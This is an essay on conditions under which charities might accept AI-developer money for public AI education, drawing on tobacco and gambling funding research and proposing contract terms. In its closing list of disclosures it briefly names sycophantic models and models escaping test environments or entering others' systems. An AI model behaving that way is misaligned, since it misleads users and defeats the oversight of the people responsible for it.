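In 2007 thirty researchers, campaigners and funders met in Austin, Texas, to discuss whether tobacco companies could ever pay for research in an acceptable way. Some of them took the companies' money, and others thought nobody should. Two years later Cohen, Zeller and colleagues, in *Criteria for evaluating tobacco control research funding programs*, set out eight things to check:

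1. the process for choosing projects is public, and the reviewers don't work for the industry;
2. applicants compete for the money;
3. researchers own their data and may publish what they find;
4. the industry has no say in which questions they study;
5. an independent board runs the body without needing the sponsor's approval;
6. the body has written rules on conflicts of interest and enforces them;
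7. the companies gain little publicity that works against public health;
8. the arrangement has a realistic chance of coming about.

Cohen and colleagues applied these criteria to four sources of money: a tax or licence fee, a court order or settlement, voluntary gifts through an independent body, and voluntary gifts directly to universities. The sources that best protected the research were the hardest to set up, while direct gifts were the easiest and protected it least. They warned that even a tax can go wrong if legislators compromise by giving the industry a seat on the panel that spends the money.

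The ratings are the judgement of seven people, one of whom worked for the Health Effects Institute, which the group held up as a model for voluntary gifts. But anyone can check a body's rules against the criteria if the rules are public. Some of the same researchers later tried this with the foundation that Philip Morris International financed. *PMI-funded foundation for a smoke-free world* (2024) reports that they could not complete a thorough assessment, because the foundation had not announced how it would govern itself or make decisions. A charity could reasonably count such missing information as a failure to meet the criteria.

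Peter Adams, of the University of Auckland, starts from the recipient's side. Adams and Gregan (2024), in *Moral jeopardy, conflicts of interest and the integrity of public health research*, describe his procedure, called PERIL after the initials of its five points:

- **Purpose:** how far the funder's aims differ from the recipient's;
- **Extent:** how much the recipient would rely on the money;
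- **Relevant harm:** how much damage the product does;
- **Identifiers:** how visibly the funder's name would attach to the recipient;
- **Link:** how directly the money passes between them.

Staff, managers and ideally the board rate each point from "low" to "very high" and then discuss the overall risk. Adams and Gregan prefer a scale because a choice between clean and corrupt makes people defensive and ends the discussion. A charity for lonely teenagers would probably rate "purpose" "very high" for a maker of chatbot companions. A library teaching people to check a translation tool's output might rate it "low" for the tool's developer.

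"Extent" is the hardest point for most recipients. In *Reducing the moral jeopardy associated with receiving funds*, Adams and Rossen suggest that a board might see 5% of its income as expendable, but would hesitate to criticise a funder that supplied 10% or more. These figures are illustrations, not measured thresholds. Adams and Rossen also cite a Canadian survey in which a fifth of the nonprofits that had received gambling grants got more than half their revenue from those grants. One respondent wrote that the staff and board were always debating the ethics, but that the need for operating money "usually wins out".

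A charity that received $4 million a year from a developer would need an annual budget of $80 million to keep that share at 5%. Few charities have budgets that large, so most would have to rely mainly on other safeguards. PERIL also leaves the rating to people who may need the money, which is a good reason to add tests that outsiders can apply.

### What disclosure does

Naming the funder is often the first remedy for a conflict of interest, and sometimes the only one. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, which includes work with George Loewenstein and Don Moore, reports an experiment in which disclosure made matters worse.

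The 147 student participants played either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. Estimators and some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, but other advisers earned more when it was high. In some of the groups with this conflict of interest, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid.

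| How advisers earned money | Average suggestion (true average $18.16) | Suggestion compared with the adviser's private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For accurate guesses, disclosed | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| For high guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
| For high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 higher |

Estimators' guesses were significantly further from the truth when they knew about the conflict. They did not discount the advice enough to make up for the extra exaggeration.

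*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) gives two explanations for why advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may expect the listener to discount what they say, or they may feel entitled to exaggerate because the listener has been warned. Later studies supported the second explanation more clearly. People judged it less unethical to mislead someone after disclosing the conflict, but the evidence on deliberate exaggeration was mixed because a smaller group of advisers toned their advice down.

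Disclosure can also put pressure on people to follow the advice. In another experiment, people chose between two dice rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. When advisers with a conflict recommended the worse roll, 52% of people took it if they did not know about the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser had disclosed it. People who had been told trusted the advice less but were uncomfortable seeming to call the adviser corrupt. The pressure eased when an outside source disclosed the conflict, when people could choose in private, or when they had time to think.

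Several other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias, especially when dishonest advisers can lose their reputation or face a penalty. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Cain was defending his own earlier results, but the objection matters for education because a lesson can mislead students without lying, by leaving out when not to use a chatbot.

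The best evidence for disclosure is that it makes people less likely to accept a conflict of interest in the first place. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers helped others estimate the number of filled dots in a grid, and chose whether to be paid for accuracy or for overestimates. Without disclosure, 63% chose to be paid for overestimates, compared with 33% when they knew the other person would find out. In a further experiment with 248 university alumni, the figures were 39% without disclosure, 23% when it was voluntary and 16% when it was compulsory.

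None of these experiments involved a school lesson. A pupil reading a leaflet doesn't have to face the funder, so the pupil probably feels less pressure to comply than participants in the dice experiment did. But a charity that must publish a contract before signing it may think harder about whether to sign, and a company that has put its name on a lesson may feel freer to promote itself.

Disclosure also has to reach the people who see the lesson. DrinkWise, the Australian alcohol body, describes itself as independent, and Witchalls and colleagues cite studies in which the public did not know that the industry helps fund it. *Conflicted and confused?* reports that British universities' rules on tobacco money often leave unclear whether a ban covers money that arrives through a foundation. A useful notice would name the original funder and explain what it did. *The Tobacco Industry's Role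 in the 16 Cities Study* similarly recommends that journals ask about a sponsor's part in the research as well as its money.

"Identifiers" that name a funder also advertise it. A sentence in plain type, without a logo, would tell readers who paid while giving the company as little publicity as possible.

### Control of the board and the money

**Independent appointment** prevents the funder from choosing the people who decide the message, as gambling companies partly did when half of GambleAware's trustees had industry links. According to advice the Gambling Commission published before Britain adopted a levy, the voluntary system was "not fit for purpose" and an independent board should oversee the money. Outside bodies have appointed directors of the truth campaign, and teachers' associations, consumer groups and research councils could do the same for an AI fund.

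The weak point is who appoints the board. A government that wants AI in every classroom may choose directors who share that goal. The body's governing documents also need to include its promises of independence. The former Philip Morris foundation has promised to take no more tobacco money, but Expose Tobacco objects in *Foundation For A Smoke-Free World Tax Return Suggests Little Has Changed* that the foundation's bylaws did not clearly define the promise. Expose Tobacco campaigns against the industry, but anyone can check this claim against the bylaws.

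**Money committed for years** gives the recipient less reason to please the funder to win the next grant. Car makers normally sign up to the Health Effects Institute for five years at a time. But a funder can end a commitment early, as Philip Morris International did about halfway through a 12-year pledge. Paying the full sum into an independent trust at the start would prevent this. The recipient could still become friendlier to the funder as the money ran out, unless it had other funders or savings.

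**Pooling money from rival developers** keeps lessons from favouring one product but, as with the teachers' academy, does little about interests the funders share. It also wouldn't bring each funder's share down to a comfortable level, because 5% each would require 20 equal funders, and there are fewer large AI developers than that. Adding a different kind of funder, such as a government agency or a foundation with no stake in AI sales, would give more protection than adding a fourth developer.

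Pooling developers' money could make lessons blander if every developer can object to the content. Developers disagree about regulation, and a joint committee might agree only to leave the subject out. A pooled fund therefore needs an independent board more than a single donor's fund does.

### Control of the content

The truth campaign's settlement barred "vilification", and Lorillard used the clause to threaten the campaign for more than four years. **A right to criticise the funder** should therefore cover accurate criticism in any tone, and payments should continue during any dispute. A charity may still never use this right, but outsiders can check whether it has ever published something its funder would have preferred to keep quiet.

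**Separating the funded work from product training and lobbying** keeps a course on judging AI from becoming a course on using one company's tools, and a public information campaign from promoting a law the sponsor favours. But a strict ban on anything political could rule out lessons on society-level risk. The contract should let the funded body explain competing proposals, including ones the funder opposes, without campaigning for any of them.

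**A required minimum of content** would address the failures of the alcohol lessons and, more generally, of teaching that treats risk as the individual's responsibility. For AI, it would cover what users can do, how the product's design and the company's income create risks, and what laws exist or are under debate. The opioid prescribers' courses followed an outline from the American regulator, but nobody could show what the courses achieved. An outline can ensure that a course includes a subject, but not that the course teaches it thoroughly or well.

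### Checks by outsiders

**Evaluation by outsiders** guards against sponsors who measure popularity or publish only good news. According to a review cited in *New image, same tactics*, only 46% of the outcomes that the e-cigarette maker JUUL Labs had specified in advance for its clinical trials were reported or properly declared. Registering an evaluation in a public database before it starts makes missing results visible but doesn't force anyone to publish them, so the contract must require publication.

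An evaluation can still test the wrong thing, so the contract should require a test of how pupils use a chatbot, not of how informed they feel. Cohen and colleagues also recommend that a respected outside group review the whole funding body about every five years and publish its report. Reviewers could notice that nobody had commissioned lessons the funder would have objected to, which a trial of an existing lesson would not show.

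### How existing arrangements do

The table applies these tests to four AI arrangements and to the Digital Resilience Fund, the settlement-funded body that Laroia and Slaiman propose. "Not stated" means that the answer is not clear from the public announcements.

| Test | Teachers' academy | Public First Action | Youth AI Safety Institute | Anthropic's public benefit fund | Digital Resilience Fund |
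|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public can see who paid and what part they played | Partly: funders named, their say over courses unclear | Partly: Anthropic announced its gifts | Yes: website discloses the conflict | Not stated | Yes: public spending dashboards |
| The payer does not choose the people in charge | Not stated | Yes | Partly: editorial independence promised | No: Anthropic owns the fund | Undecided |
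| The payer cannot withdraw the money | Partly: five-year pledges | Partly: further gifts optional | Not stated | No | Yes, once a settlement pays |
| The funders have different interests | No: all three want AI in schools | Partly: other large donors | Partly: foundations and individuals too | No | Not needed if payers have no say |
| The body can criticise its payer | Partly: it pressed Microsoft on privacy | Not stated | Partly: promised, not yet tested by renewal | Not stated | Depends on the settlement |
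| Product training and lobbying are separate | No: OpenAI supplies product access and credits | No: it campaigns for laws | Partly: its parent ran a ballot campaign with OpenAI | Partly: no lobbying or political gifts | Yes |
| Lessons must cover design and policy | Not stated | Partly: policy, but the laws it favours | Partly: product design | Not stated | Partly: only harms linked to a lawsuit |
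| Outsiders run registered evaluations | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The settlement-funded body does best on control of the money, but its proposers haven't decided how it would be governed, and that could still undo the advantage. The academy's most serious weaknesses are the product credits and the uncertainty over who can veto a lesson. The union could resolve that uncertainty by publishing its contracts with the three companies.

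Public First Action fails the separation test because it exists to press for laws. Funding it may be a legitimate way to support a law, but a school should not treat the group's leaflets as neutral teaching material. Courses that developers write themselves also fail most of the tests.

### A $20 million grant, clause by clause

Suppose a developer offers a charity $20 million to teach families about AI over five years. Each of Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action was the same size. The charity's first draft of the contract looks ordinary, and nobody intends to distort anything.

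| Clause | Captured form | Sound form |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help families to use AI confidently and responsibly | Teach families how AI works, how it can harm them, how companies earn money from it and which rules are under debate |
| Payment | $4 million a year, subject to annual review | All $20 million goes into an independent trust on signing, and the trust pays it out on fixed dates |
| Board | The developer fills two of nine seats | Three outside bodies choose every member, and nobody with current ties to an AI developer may serve |
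| Review | Both parties approve materials before publication | The developer has ten working days to point out factual errors, and the charity publishes the comments with its replies |
| Criticism | Neither party will harm the other's reputation | The charity may criticise the developer and its products, and a dispute does not stop payments |
| Products | Every participating school gets free accounts | No accounts or credits; lessons use examples from several developers' models |
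| Credit | The developer's logo appears on each lesson | One plain sentence states who paid, how much, and what part the developer played |
| Lobbying | The developer may publicise the partnership | The developer may list the grant in its accounts but not cite it in advertising or to lawmakers |
| Evaluation | The charity reports learner numbers and satisfaction | A university that the board selects registers a trial in advance and publishes the results |
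| Ending | The developer may renew | No new grant from this developer for three years |

Under the sound contract, the board might spend $17 million on lessons ($3.4 million a year), $1.5 million on evaluation, $0.5 million on legal costs, and $1 million on keeping the staff employed at the end while the charity looks for other funding to replace the developer's money.

In the second year, the charity writes a lesson on homework that pupils should do without a chatbot. Under the captured contract, the developer's education manager calls it unbalanced and asks for changes. Both parties must approve the lesson and the annual review is two months away, so the charity rewrites it to recommend "using AI thoughtfully". Under the sound contract, the manager points out that one of the cited studies used an old model. With the remaining money already in the trust, the charity corrects that sentence,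 keeps the rest and publishes the exchange.

Payment and review matter most in this example, because a right to criticise the developer means little if the developer can stop the money or veto a lesson. The sound contract still leaves the developer one source of influence, because it chose the charity and could have chosen one already inclined to treat it gently. It could avoid this by giving the money to the trust first and letting the board invite applications, which is the second of Cohen and colleagues' criteria.

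### The cost of strict terms

Some people will object that a levy, the safest source of money, is also the least likely to be introduced. It needs a government that is willing to impose it, and Britain took more than 20 years to replace voluntary donations from the gambling industry. A government that sees AI mainly as a route to growth may prefer to fund courses like the US Labor Department's. Public support may be less of an obstacle. *Public opinion on policy interventions for regulating four unhealthy commodity industries* found that British adults surveyed in 2023 were more likely to favour levies on the tobacco, alcohol, gambling and unhealthy food industries than measures that raised prices for consumers. The survey did not cover AI.

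Lawsuits can raise money without action by a national legislature. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta under the state's consumer law for misleading parents about the safety of its platforms, according to Laroia and Slaiman. But state attorneys general are limited in how they can spend such money. Private trusts can start sooner than levies or settlements. A charity that accepts a trust should refuse any clause that stops it from supporting a levy later.

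A second objection is that developers will reject strict terms and spend the money on their own courses, or not spend it at all. Some probably will, and a school with no other support may lose something useful. But in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, many advisers accepted a less profitable arrangement when they would have had to disclose the more profitable one. Car makers have also financed independent research since 1980, though they had a regulator and a reason to want evidence it would believe, and AI developers mostly lack both.

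A developer that wants the public to take its warnings seriously has its own reason to accept such terms. The World Health Organization did not cooperate with the foundation that Philip Morris International funded, and the foundation is still associated with the company even though the payments have ended. Expose Tobacco's *Global Action to End Smoking Tax Return Suggests Business as Usual* (2025) argues that the renamed foundation still relied on cigarette money and had found no large new donors.

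A charity negotiating with a developer could accept a single funder, a smaller sum or a shorter programme without losing much, as long as the payment is irrevocable and the developer has no veto over the lessons. If the developer refuses those two terms, the charity should turn down money for anything that covers the developer's own products or the laws it lobbies on. A narrower grant, such as one for computers or teachers' travel, carries less risk.

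### What developers should publish themselves

A charity can't explain a dangerous capability until someone discloses it, and the developer usually knows about it first. Some warnings, especially urgent ones, are also more useful in the developer's own words. If a model is found to help people break into hospital computers, the public should not have to wait for a board to commission educational material about it.

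Anthropic has proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to test those that pose catastrophic risks, tell the public what they find, submit the findings to independent evaluators and maintain strong security. It also wants governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims and to slow or block dangerous models. These duties would give independent educators much better material on society-level risk, but not on everyday use.

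Whoever pays for education, developers should publish:

- the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, with the methods and the evaluators' names;
- serious incidents, including models that escape from test environments or enter other people's systems;
- error rates on the subjects people commonly ask about, such as health, law and schoolwork, broken down by language and age group where possible;
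- known faults such as sycophancy, and whether each new version has reduced them;
- how long people use the product, especially minors and people who talk to it for companionship, and which design choices or prices encourage longer use;
- complaints of serious harm, in numbers and categories that protect the people involved;
- every grant for public education, with its contract, beside the company's lobbying positions on the same subjects.

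Some results should not be fully public. Detailed instructions for making a pathogen or attacking a power grid would help people who want to cause harm, so a developer could give those to a government or an independent evaluator and publish a summary that the evaluator has checked. The evaluator should also confirm that the developer is withholding details to protect the public, not to hide embarrassing results such as a high error rate.
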